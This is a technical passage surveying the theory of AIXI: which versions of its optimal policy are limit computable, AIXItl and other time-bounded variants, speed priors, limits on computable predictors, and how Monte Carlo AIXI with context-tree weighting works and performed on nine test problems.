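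### A version of AIXI that a program can approach

The second row is Leike and Hutter's main positive result. For any universal machine, some ε-optimal policy for AIXI with the recursive value and an infinite horizon is limit computable. At stage k, a program runs the first k hypotheses for k steps each to get a lower estimate of ξ. It plans k steps ahead with this estimate, divides by the estimated probability of the history, rounds the results, and outputs an action. As k grows, the output for any history changes only finitely often. No such result holds in general for the iterative value, because the hardness proof in the previous section also applies to almost-optimal policies.

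Leike and Hutter let the tolerance ε shrink to zero over the agent's lifetime at any computable rate, such as 1/t or 2^(−t), and the policy remains limit computable. They conclude in the 2015 version of their paper that settling for ε-optimality is not very restrictive. This is true of expected reward under ξ, but two policies of nearly equal value may still behave very differently, which matters for safety.

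### Almost-optimal policies are still not computable

Leike and Hutter also prove a lower bound by constructing a universal machine for which every policy within ε = 1/9 of AIXI's best value solves the halting problem. The construction reuses the mixture ½ν + ⅛ξ from the previous section, but now only one search has to succeed. After a signal that names a program n, action β gives reward 1 forever if n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Action α still gives reward 1/2 forever.

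When the signal arrives, the agent gives ν a weight of 4/5 and ξ a weight of 1/5. The better action leads by 1/2 in ν, which adds 0.4 to its lead in the mixture. ξ can cancel at most 0.2 of this, so the better action still leads by at least 0.2. Leike and Hutter use a cruder estimate that leaves a lead of 1/8, which is why they set the tolerance ε at 1/9. An agent that picks the worse action loses more than this tolerance, so an ε-optimal policy must take β exactly when program n halts.

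For other machines, the proof shows only that the exact policy is not computable. It uses an adversarial environment that gives reward 0 until the agent deviates from a program P. This argument can fail if the policy is allowed a fixed tolerance. As long as the agent follows P, every reward is 0, and a much simpler environment that always gives reward 0 predicts this equally well. Suppose the simple environment takes 10 bits to describe and the adversarial one, which has to contain P, takes 40. The adversarial environment then never has more than about a billionth of the weight in the agent's beliefs, so it adds no more than that to the expected reward from deviating, which is well within a tolerance of 0.01. If the tolerance shrinks to zero over time, it eventually falls below the adversarial environment's weight, and the original argument works again.

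A different adversary also works for a fixed tolerance if we consider histories that P would never produce. Let the environment μ give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from P's, and 0 otherwise. For any history that fits μ, ξ assigns the rewards a probability of at least w(μ), the prior weight of μ. Let c be the greatest lower bound of these probabilities, which is positive because w(μ) is. Some history h that fits μ has a probability below c/0.99, and every continuation of h that fits μ still has a probability of at least c. So after h, ξ assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to the rewards following μ forever, whatever the agent does. Following P from there is worth at most 0.01, while always choosing a different action from P's is worth at least 0.99.

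P therefore loses at least 0.98 at h, and we can bring the loss as close to 1 as we like by replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1. So for every universal machine and every ε below 1, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI. In a history like h, it is as if someone other than P chose the actions, sometimes agreeing with P and sometimes not, until the pattern in the rewards became obvious.

The result would fail if the definition covered only histories that the policy itself can produce. A mixture can be dominated by an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows P, but gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. If all other environments together have less than ε of the belief, deviating is worth less than ε, so P is within ε of the best value on its own path. Leike calls this kind of prior dogmatic. Any computable policy can be made almost optimal in this weaker sense by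 choosing a suitable machine.

### No rule for when to stop

Here, the ε in "ε-optimal" limits how far the action on which the calculation finally settles can fall short of optimal. At any particular stage before then, the current action may be much worse. This differs from a precision fixed in advance, which a program can reach only for functions that are "estimable" in the terminology of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

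Every computable stopping rule stops too early after infinitely many histories. Suppose a program N could take any history h and return a number of stages after which the current action is good enough. Running the calculation for N(h) stages and then acting would be a computable ε-optimal policy, which is impossible for the machine that Leike and Hutter constructed and, by the argument above, for every other universal machine. A rule that failed on only finitely many histories is also impossible, because a table of corrections would make it perfect.

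In practice an engineer would set a budget, such as a trillion stages per move, or t² stages at step t. A procedure with a computable budget is itself a program, so there is an adversarial environment in which it gets reward 0 forever. A larger budget only changes which environment is adversarial. Such an environment has to predict the agent's every move and is not a typical task. Every computable agent has one, so this is no reason to prefer one program to another. But it does mean that no computable budget guarantees a value within ε of the best in every computable environment.

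The agent also has to act on provisional answers. If it acts at stage 1,000 and the calculation would have settled on a different action at stage 1,000,000, the agent has already taken the wrong action. The limit policy specifies what to do after that, but the agent may already be in a trap.

Limit computability guarantees that, for any single history, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach a good answer, and that running the calculation for longer cannot leave it permanently on a bad one. For a known computable environment that never ends, the values are computable, so there is also a rule for when to stop.

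### An agent that explores enough

Even exact AIXI may fail to learn the best behaviour in its true environment, because it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, the gap between the best value and the agent's value, averaged over all steps so far, converges to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. Leike and Hutter describe weak asymptotic optimality as the only non-trivial objective notion of optimality then known for general reinforcement learning. It is objective because it does not depend on the prior.

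Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, achieves weak asymptotic optimality by adding exploration to AIXI. At each step t, BayesExp considers how much it could expect to learn about the environment within a limited horizon. If this expected information gain exceeds a threshold εₜ, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise, it follows AIXI for one step. Its exploration maximises the expected change in the agent's beliefs. An agent that sought out unpredictable percepts instead could be distracted by pure noise, which is always surprising but teaches it nothing.

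BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies both to explore and to collect reward, so ties again raise the upper bound to Δ⁰₃. Leike and Hutter leave open whether it is limit computable, and expect that it is not. They do construct a limit-computable agent with the same guarantee. It replaces AIXI by a policy within 2^(−t) of the best value under ξ, and the exploring policy by one within εₜ/2 of the greatest expected information gain. (They keep an exact comparison with the threshold, which could switch forever if the two numbers were equal, but rounding solves this problem too.)

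The thresholds must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that Hₜ/(t·εₜ) also goes to zero, where Hₜ is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount. Each exploration phase should yield more than εₜ of information, and the agent has a limited amount to learn, so there should be at most on the order of 1/εₜ phases of length Hₜ. The condition ensures that the share of the first t steps spent in these phases goes to zero. With γ = 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, a phase at step ten billion lasts 1,146 steps, and Hₜ/(t·εₜ) is about 0.01. Some discounts that decline much more slowly than geometric ones make Hₜ grow in proportion to t, in which case no agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

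The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) permanently loses some value in exchange for simpler exploration. It is a modified version of Self-AIXI, which takes the action it predicts will have the highest value. The original attempt to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The modified agent also takes random actions at a fixed rate, and the paper argues that it eventually comes within some ε of the optimal value without those assumptions. Because the random actions never stop, ε depends on their rate and does not go to zero.

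### Must an ideal be limit computable?

Both limit-computable agents meet Leike and Hutter's requirement that any ideal of a perfect agent be limit computable. The requirement is a reason to prefer the recursive definition of value to the iterative one, and Solomonoff's prior to the version that leaves out programs that stop printing.

Their own introductions contain a counterexample to the stronger claim that theoretical answers that fail the test are "useless". They credit AIXI with inspiring "impressive applications" and cite the working agent of Veness and colleagues. Hutter's original AIXI fails the test for some universal mixtures, and nobody has shown that the exact recursive version passes it. AIXI was still useful to the working agent's designers because it showed them which parts to combine, namely a Bayesian mixture of models and a planner that uses it.

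The requirement is also very weak. If someone replaced the first trillion outputs of a limit procedure with random actions, it would still converge to the same policy. Leike makes a similar complaint about asymptotic optimality, which doesn't depend on any finite number of steps. An agent can therefore be "arbitrarily lazy" and still satisfy it, and an agent caught in a trap satisfies it trivially because all its remaining actions are equally bad. He would prefer guarantees about finite times but says they are impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

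Although AIXI is incomputable, *From AGI to ASI* uses it as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted towards simple ones. The score is not computable either, but the paper suggests that, given the right algorithms, more computation and data would in principle improve an agent's score. This is consistent with the results on ε-optimality, because the score is an average taken from the start and does not require good behaviour after every history. With γ = 0.99, an agent that follows the best plan for the first 459 steps loses at most 0.01, whatever it does afterwards. That plan is a finite table, so some program contains it. Computable agents can therefore come as close to AIXI's score as we like. However, for the machine that Leike and Hutter constructed, no program can take an arbitrary ε and print a table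 that scores within ε of AIXI.

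## What do time-bounded versions of AIXI guarantee?

No program comes within a fixed distance of AIXI's best value after every history. A more modest aim is to find a program that does at least as well as every policy below a certain length and running time. Hutter proposed an agent with this aim, now called AIXItl, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and discussed its limitations in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

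### Choosing among policies

Hutter rejects the obvious way to bound AIXI, which is to keep only the environments that have at most l bits and run within t steps, and then plan as AIXI does. The search through possible futures still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the resulting agent is expected to beat only other agents that search exhaustively. In chess, an exhaustive search that has to finish in a reasonable time plays very badly.

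AIXItl therefore limits the policies instead of the environments. It runs many complete policy programs side by side and copies the action of one of them, without doing any planning itself. These programs may use any shortcut that fits into l bits and can store intermediate results from one step to the next.

The ideal way to choose among them would be by their expected reward under the universal mixture ξ, which no program can compute. So each program p has to output two things at every step: an action and a number v, its estimate of its own future reward. AIXItl admits p only if there is a proof that v is never too high:

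$$\mathrm{VA}(p):\qquad v^{p}(h)\;\le\;V_{\xi}^{p}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h .$$

Here V is the expected future reward before division by the probability of the history. That probability is the same for all programs, so it does not affect their ranking.

The algorithm takes three limits: l on the length of a program, t on its running time per step, and n on the length of a proof.

1. Write out all strings of n bits, and keep every program p for which one of them is a proof of VA(p).
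2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program for at most t steps on the history so far. If a program does not finish in time, set its v to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest v, receive the next percept, and return to instruction 3.

Up to constant factors, the setup takes n²·2ⁿ operations and each step takes 2^l·t. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a step takes about a billion operations, or about one second at a billion operations per second. With n = 100, the setup takes about 10³⁴ operations, or 400 quadrillion years at the same speed. Even these limits are far too small to be useful, since 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text, and a proof about a program has to be longer than the program.

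### What AIXItl is best at

Hutter's theorem applies to every program p that has at most l bits, runs for at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than n. After every history, AIXItl acts on a v at least as high as p's. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p in this sense. He adds that, roughly speaking, if the problems of AI have any computable solution, AIXItl is one.

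The theorem proves less than that, because a policy can act well without being able to justify a high v. Consider a program that plays excellent chess and always outputs v = 0, which is a valid estimate because rewards are never negative. AIXItl will rank any program with a positive v above it, however badly that other program plays. To output a high v, the chess program would need a provable lower bound on its expected reward under a mixture of all environments. Hutter lists this among the limitations. He doubts that complex policies can produce good actions without some justification process, but concedes that this process may not translate into a bound on reward within a reasonable time.

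The theorem also compares estimates, not rewards, and AIXItl can earn less than a policy it admitted. Suppose program P starts a project worth 0.9 and outputs v = 0.9 (values here are divided by the probability of the history). At the next step, continuing is still worth 0.9, but P can establish only v = 0.1 in the time allowed. Program Q outputs v = 0.2 for abandoning the project and collecting a small reward. All three estimates are valid. AIXItl follows P once and then switches to Q, so it gets about 0.2, while P alone would have got 0.9. Hutter mentions the related difficulty that a policy may have to continue a strategy another policy began, like taking over someone else's game of chess.

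### What the proofs depend on

Leike constructs a universal machine for which AIXItl has no policy to follow. He uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, as the proof system. A program q searches the consequences of these axioms for a contradiction. Leike's machine runs policy programs normally, except that at step k it first checks whether q has found a contradiction within k steps. If so, the machine outputs the value estimate v = 2 for every program. No value can exceed 1, so a contradiction would make every program's estimate invalid.

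If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never finds a contradiction, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But a proof of VA(p) for any p would imply that q never finds a contradiction. Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So no program passes the test, however large l, t and n are. The construction works for any proof system that cannot prove its own consistency. A designer is unlikely to choose such a machine by accident, but the example shows that the guarantee depends on how one describes the machine as well as on what the machine does.

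For an ordinary machine and a proof system strong enough to reason about it, AIXItl approaches AIXI as all three limits grow. A program can stop the limit procedure for ε-optimal AIXI at stage i, before the division and the rounding, and output the expected reward of its plan as v. The hypotheses it has not yet counted can only add to the plan's value, so one general argument proves that v is a valid lower bound for every i. As i grows, v converges to the best possible value. Once AIXItl admits such a program, the highest v among all admitted programs must be at least as close to the best value. The policy that AIXItl follows at that moment is worth at least that v, so it is nearly optimal too.

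Only finitely many histories are possible in the first m steps, so large enough limits on time and program length make AIXItl's choices nearly optimal after all of them. With discounting, rewards after step m hardly matter when m is large. As the limits grow, AIXItl's total expected reward therefore converges to AIXI's, and the loss from switching between programs disappears.

This argument works only if a program can approach the value from below, so Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history. Wyeth and Hutter also identify this property as the basis for a convergence proof, citing Theorem 13.2.4 of the 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. They add that the result depends on the strength of the proof system.

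Leike, by contrast, writes that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI, which is correct for his machine but not for every machine. He considers AIXItl needlessly complicated because one could instead put a time limit on the procedure that converges to an ε-optimal policy.

### Hypotheses that always finish

Another approach is to remove the programs that run forever from the mixture. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) defines an agent called UCAI, whose hypotheses are programs of any length in a language where every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus (a simple functional programming language). If total reward lies between 0 and 1, UCAI can estimate an action's value to within 0.001 by running programs until the rest have less than 0.001 of the prior weight. This estimate has a known margin of error, unlike the provisional answers of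 a limit procedure. Exact ties would still prevent a choice, so Katayama adds tiny random amounts to the prior weights, which makes the probability of a tie zero.

UCAI is optimal for its own mixture, but that mixture leaves out every environment that the language cannot express, and UCAI has no fixed limit on its time per step. The comparison in Katayama's title also depends on describing AIXItl as an agent that limits its environment programs. Hutter's limits apply to policies, which AIXItl judges by their value under the full universal mixture, whereas UCAI restricts the environments.

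### Priors that penalise slow programs

A speed prior keeps all programs but gives less weight to slow ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse his prior, which they call S_Fast, and a variant of their own, S_Kt. If t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print the string x, then

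$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the second formula is correct up to a constant factor. Suppose a 10-bit program takes 1,024 steps to print x, and a 15-bit program takes 16 steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the longer program 1/32 of the weight of the shorter one. S_Kt gives it twice the weight, because it is 64 times as fast. S_Fast gives it only 1/16, because it counts length twice.

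Slow programs have little influence under either prior. For S_Kt, the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t.

A predictor that uses S_Kt makes few mistakes if a reasonably fast program prints the data. Suppose the predictor always guesses the more probable next symbol, 0 or 1. When it is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. But that probability can't fall below the contribution of the program p that prints the sequence, so the predictor makes at most |p| + log₂ t(p,x) mistakes. If p has 1,000 bits and takes n² steps to print n symbols, the predictor makes at most 1,040 mistakes in the first million symbols and 1,080 in the first trillion. Solomonoff's prior, which ignores running time, would guarantee at most 1,000.

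Filan and colleagues extend this result to random sources. They assume that some program can calculate the source's probabilities, at least up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the string. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let L be the total expected loss over n symbols of a predictor that knows the source. The predictor based on S_Kt loses at most

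$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

more than that. D_n is the KL divergence between the source and S_Kt, a measure of how much worse S_Kt predicts the source's data than the source's own probabilities do. It grows no faster than the logarithm of n, with a constant that depends on the source. If L is 100,000 and D_n is 1,000, for example, the extra loss is at most 22,000.

Filan and colleagues prove such a bound for S_Fast only for deterministic sources. The program for a random sequence includes the random bits, and S_Fast counts each of these twice. The proof then allows the extra loss to grow in proportion to n, which is no guarantee. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound holds for random sources, but left the question open in 2016.

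S_Fast is easier to compute, however. The following times are for approximations within a fixed relative error.

| Prior | Sources with a proven loss bound | Computing time for any string of n symbols | Computing time if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | deterministic, polynomial time | at most exponential, not polynomial | polynomial |
| S_Kt | deterministic or random, polynomial time | at most doubly exponential, not polynomial | at most exponential in a power of n |

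The algorithm for both priors runs programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length |p| runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so in phase 10 a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. After k phases, the missing part of S_Fast is at most about 2^(−k). For S_Kt, it may be as much as 2/(k+1), because so many long programs finish quickly. Reducing the missing part to 0.001 takes 10 phases for S_Fast, or about 18,000 steps in total. Guaranteeing the same for S_Kt takes 1,999 phases and more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps.

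Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general, for much the same reason that M is not computable at all. If one were, a polynomial-time program could print a sequence that the prior always predicts wrongly, but the prior should make only logarithmically many mistakes on any sequence printed by a polynomial-time program.

These are results about prediction, where the predictor doesn't influence the data. They don't cover an agent that uses a speed prior to plan.

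### Why no single predictor is enough

The same kind of adversary limits every computable substitute for the universal mixture. In an appendix to *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), Suwandi considers any predictor ρ whose probabilities a program can compute to any precision. Let ξ be a mixture, normalised so that no probability is missing, that gives a positive weight to every computable sequence of zeros and ones. Then there is a number w > 0 such that, for every horizon H,

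$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\;\ge\;w\,H\log_2(8/5)-1,$$

where the divergence is over the first H symbols and in bits. Since w does not depend on H, the right-hand side grows without limit.

To prove this, Suwandi uses a program that estimates ρ's probabilities with an error of at most 1/8 and prints whichever symbol looks less likely. Because the program uses estimates, it never has to decide whether a probability is exactly 1/2. Each printed symbol has a true probability of at most 5/8 under ρ, so ρ gives the first H symbols a probability of at most (5/8)^H. Because the sequence is computable, ξ gives it some weight w and therefore gives its first H symbols a probability of at least w. This sequence contributes about 0.68·w·H bits to the divergence, and all other sequences together can reduce the total by at most one bit.

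The smaller w is, the longer the sequence must be before the bound is informative. If w is 1/1,024, the divergence is at least 661 bits after a million symbols. If w is 2^(−40), the bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, until about 1.6 trillion symbols. A program for the sequence can consist of ρ's own code and a few extra instructions, so w is at least about 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that code in bits. For a neural network with billions of bits of parameters, w may be so small that the bound is uninformative at any realistic horizon.

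The bound also applies to S_Kt once its predictions are rescaled to add up to 1. This is consistent with S_Kt's guarantee, because no polynomial-time program can print the adversarial sequence. The obvious program for it has to compute S_Kt at every step, which may take doubly exponential time. If printing n symbols takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, the earlier limit of |p| + log₂ t(p,x) mistakes is more than 2ⁿ, which exceeds the n mistakes made by a predictor that is always wrong. The guarantee for S_Kt also applies to each fast source separately, while Suwandi's divergence is an average over a mixture that includes arbitrarily slow sources. Katayama's agent avoids a contradiction in a similar way, because its language cannot express the sequence that defeats its predictions.

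Suwandi's result doesn't rule out using a different predictor for each horizon, and his main theorems concern finite horizons. For any one horizon H, the probabilities under ξ form a finite table, and some program can store a good approximation of it. But if ξ weights sequences by 2^(−K), no single program can take H as input and produce a predictor whose divergence stays below a common limit. For H = 2^k, the sequence constructed against that predictor can be computed from a fixed program and the number k, so its weight falls no faster than about 1/k². The product of this weight and H therefore grows without limit.

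## How does Monte Carlo AIXI work, and what has been shown for it?

Every computable substitute for the universal mixture fails on some computable sequence, so anyone building an agent has to choose which environments to exclude. Veness and colleagues excluded those in which the next percept depends on more than a fixed number of recent bits. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses context-tree weighting instead of the mixture over all programs, and a tree search over sampled futures instead of exhaustive search. Unlike AIXItl, it needs no proofs about programs, and it runs on an ordinary workstation.

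### Predicting from recent bits

The agent encodes every action, observation and reward in bits, and predicts observations and rewards one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. To use such a tree, the agent reads the history backwards from the latest bit, taking one branch for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf. The bits it has read are the context, and the leaf holds a probability that the next bit is 1.

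Veness and colleagues give an example of a tree with three leaves. If the latest bit is a 1, the agent looks no further back. If it is a 0, the agent also checks the bit before it. After 1110, the agent reaches the leaf for "a 0 preceded by a 1", which gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1. A tree can therefore use a long context where that helps and a short one elsewhere.

The probabilities at the leaves come from counts. If a context has so far preceded a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives the next bit a probability of

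$$\Pr(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. This is 1/2 before any data, 3/4 after a single 1, and about 0.95 after ten ones in a row. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no single surprise can eliminate a tree.

### Averaging over all trees

The agent does not know which tree is right, and there are far too many to check separately. With contexts of at most three bits there are 26 trees, with five bits 458,330, and the agent's contexts are between 32 and 96 bits long. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact average over all of them with one recursion. For each context n, it averages the case in which the tree stops at n with the case in which it splits on one more bit:

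$$P_w^{\,n}=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}^{\,n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{\,n0}\,P_w^{\,n1}.$$

Here P_KT is the probability that the KT estimator assigns to all the bits that have followed context n. The contexts n0 and n1 extend n by one older bit. At the maximum depth no further split is possible, so P_w equals P_KT.

Suppose the maximum depth is 1, and the agent sees 1010 after an initial 0. Without a split, one pair of counts covers all four bits. The KT estimator gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8, whose product is 3/128. With a split, the agent keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Both 1s follow a 0 and both 0s follow a 1, so each pair of matching bits has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the whole string has a probability of 9/64.

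The mixture gives the string a probability of 21/256, the average of 3/128 and 9/64. The split model contributes 18/256 of this, so its posterior weight is 18/21, or 6/7. Because the latest bit is a 0, the split model gives a 1 next a probability of 5/6, while the unsplit model gives it 1/2. The weighted average is 11/14, so after only four bits the agent gives the pattern a probability of about 0.79 of continuing.

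With deeper trees, P_w for n0 and n1 already includes every further way of splitting, so the value at the root averages over all trees. The factors of 1/2 also define the prior. Each decision to stop or split halves a tree's weight, so a tree that requires Γ decisions has a prior weight of 2^(−Γ). The tree with three leaves has five nodes, and if the maximum depth is 3, each node requires a decision, so the tree's weight is 1/32. This prior is a form of Ockham's razor based on the size of a tree, whereas AIXI's prior is based on the length of a program. A regularity that a very short program can describe may still need an enormous tree.

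A new bit changes only the nodes along its context, at most 97 for a depth of 96. The work per bit therefore grows with the depth, although the number of trees grows doubly exponentially.

Two changes adapt the method to an agent. First, the bits of an action become part of the context, but the agent doesn't try to predict them. Second, each bit of the percept has its own context tree, so a nine-bit percept needs nine trees, and a reward bit, for example, doesn't share counts with an observation bit.

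The contexts often cover only a few time steps, even when they are many bits long. In the Pacman problem described below, each step takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four steps.

### Planning by sampling futures

The search algorithm ρUCT builds a tree in which actions and percepts alternate, as in AIXI's planning rule, but only in the places where it looks. At a decision node the agent picks an action, and at a chance node the algorithm draws a percept at random from the mixture. One simulation has four phases:

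1. **Selection.** Starting from the present history, the algorithm moves down the existing tree until it leaves it.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a node for the new history.
3. **Playout.** From there it takes random actions and draws percepts from the mixture until it reaches the planning horizon of m steps.
4. **Updating.** It adds up the rewards of this imagined future and corrects the average reward and the visit count of each node on the path.

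When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It can stop the search at any moment and still have an action to take.

Selection has to divide the effort between actions that look good and actions that it has hardly tried. After a history h, ρUCT first tries every action once, and then picks the action a with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

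where V̂ is the average total reward so far, T counts visits, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. Suppose m is 10, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and C is 1. The algorithm has tried one action 90 times, with an average total of 6, and another 10 times, with an average of 5. The first scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83, the second 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, and the search tries the second again. With C = 0.1, it would stay with the first. A small C thus gives a deep, narrow tree, and a large C gives a shallow, bushy one.

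During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees with the simulated percepts as if they had really occurred. The search can therefore take into account what the agent would know later, so it can favor an action whose only benefit is information. After each simulation, the agent reverses these updates one by one, which takes much less computation than copying the trees.

Sampling lets the agent examine far fewer continuations than an exhaustive search would. One test problem is a maze with four actions and sixteen observations. An exhaustive search eight steps ahead would cover 64⁸ continuations, about 280 trillion, even without counting different rewards. The agent learned in this maze with 500 simulations per step.

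### What the theorems cover

Write Υ for the mixture over trees, to distinguish it from the universal mixture ξ. The main theorem about learning bounds the total prediction error over n steps, for any sequence of actions. At each step k, let E_k be the sum, over all possible percepts, of the squared difference between the true probability and the one under Υ. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[E_k]\;\le\;\ln 2\cdot\min_{\rho}\Big\{\log_2\frac{1}{w(\rho)}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Big\}.$$

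The minimum is over all models ρ in the class. The first term in the braces accounts for having to identify ρ among the other models, and the second is the KL divergence, in bits, between the true environment μ and ρ over n steps. AIXI's bound of K(μ)·ln 2 is the special case in which the class contains μ, so the second term is zero.

For an environment with a fixed tree structure and fixed probabilities, the second term grows only logarithmically. Suppose each percept is a single bit that depends on the last two bits of the history. The right tree has four leaves and takes seven decisions to describe. Learning its four probabilities over a million steps adds at most 40 bits, so the total error is at most about 33, or 0.00003 per step. But if the tree has a million leaves, each leaf is visited only once on average over the same million steps, and the theorem's error bound is too large to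 guarantee anything.

A second theorem extends this result to estimated values. For any policy and a planning horizon of at most H steps, the total squared error in the policy's estimated value is at most 2H³ times the largest squared reward, times a bracketed term like the one above. In the four-leaf example, with rewards of 0 or 1 and H = 10, this allows a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. As with AIXI, the estimates become accurate only along the policy's own path.

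The planning result takes the model as given. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the search method behind ρUCT converges in finite-horizon problems. Veness and colleagues apply this proof to ρUCT by treating each history as a separate state. With a suitable C, as the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimated value of the best plan converges to its correct value under the model, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero.

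Veness and colleagues also argue that their agent's average reward approaches the best possible one as its lifetime grows. They assume an environment in which only a fixed number of recent steps matters, the probabilities never change, and some policy keeps returning to every possible situation. The last condition excludes environments with traps, which AIXI's hypotheses include. They concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem they use applies only to a countable set of models, and the probabilities at the leaves of their trees vary continuously. Restricting those probabilities to a fine grid would fix this. But the theorem also assumes exact planning over the agent's whole remaining life, and the working agent plans only 2 to 12 steps ahead.

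None of these results bounds the distance between MC-AIXI-CTW and AIXI. If the environment fits a tree of the allowed depth, both mixtures' predictions converge to the truth, each on the history its own agent generates. Otherwise, the divergence D_n can grow forever. Suppose a light flashes on every thousandth step, and the context covers the last 96 steps. For 904 steps in each cycle, the context contains no flash, and the agent learns to give a flash a probability of about 1/904 on each of those steps. This estimate never improves, so D_n grows by about 11 bits per cycle. AIXI would soon predict each flash because its mixture contains a short program that counts to a thousand.

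The average squared error in this example is only about 0.002 per step, but the agent can still lose all the reward. Suppose pressing a button earns a reward of 1 at the moment of a flash and loses 1/100 at any other time. The estimates then always give pressing a negative expected reward, so an agent that plans with them never presses. A context of a thousand steps would solve this problem, but no fixed depth would be enough for a light that flashes at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

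MC-AIXI-CTW is also a program, if its random-number generator is counted as part of it. The earlier argument about computable policies therefore applies to it, and after some histories it loses almost all of the value that AIXI would expect under ξ.

### Nine test problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems whose rules it did not know. Several are standard exercises in acting on incomplete information. In Tiger, for instance, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Listening has a reward of -1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door to the gold has a reward of 10, and opening the door to the tiger has a reward of -100. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down and must stand up to open a door.

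In the experiments, the agent first learned while taking some random actions. It then stopped exploring, and its rewards were averaged over 5,000 steps. The table lists the resources that were enough for nearly optimal play on the eight smaller problems. The last column comes from a simpler planner that runs the same number of simulations but builds no tree. It tries each action, continues with random actions, and picks the first action with the best average reward.

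| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per step | Seconds per step | Average reward, ρUCT | Average reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze in one dimension | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
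| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent's scores in three of these environments are close to the optimum. The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. This earns an average of 1/4 per round, the same as the agent's score. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the second player can win at most 1/18 per round against a perfect opponent, or about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score of 0.06. In Tiger, the best strategy is to listen until one door has two more reports than the other. This averages about 1.08, so the agent's score of 1.12 includes a little luck.

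*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) is a shorter account that describes an earlier version, which used one context tree for all the bits of a percept. This version reached the optimum on all six problems whose optimum the researchers knew. In noughts and crosses, its main difficulty was learning not to play on an occupied square, which loses the game immediately.

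MC-AIXI-CTW also matched or beat two other programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all of the smaller problems. U-Tree splits its description of the situation whenever a statistical test finds a difference in future reward. Active-LZ combines the prediction method behind Lempel–Ziv compression with dynamic programming. Active-LZ has its own proof of eventual optimality in environments with a limited memory, so the comparison is good evidence about learning from little data. In rock-paper-scissors, Active-LZ was still short of the optimum after 100 million steps, while the earlier version of MC-AIXI-CTW needed at most a million.

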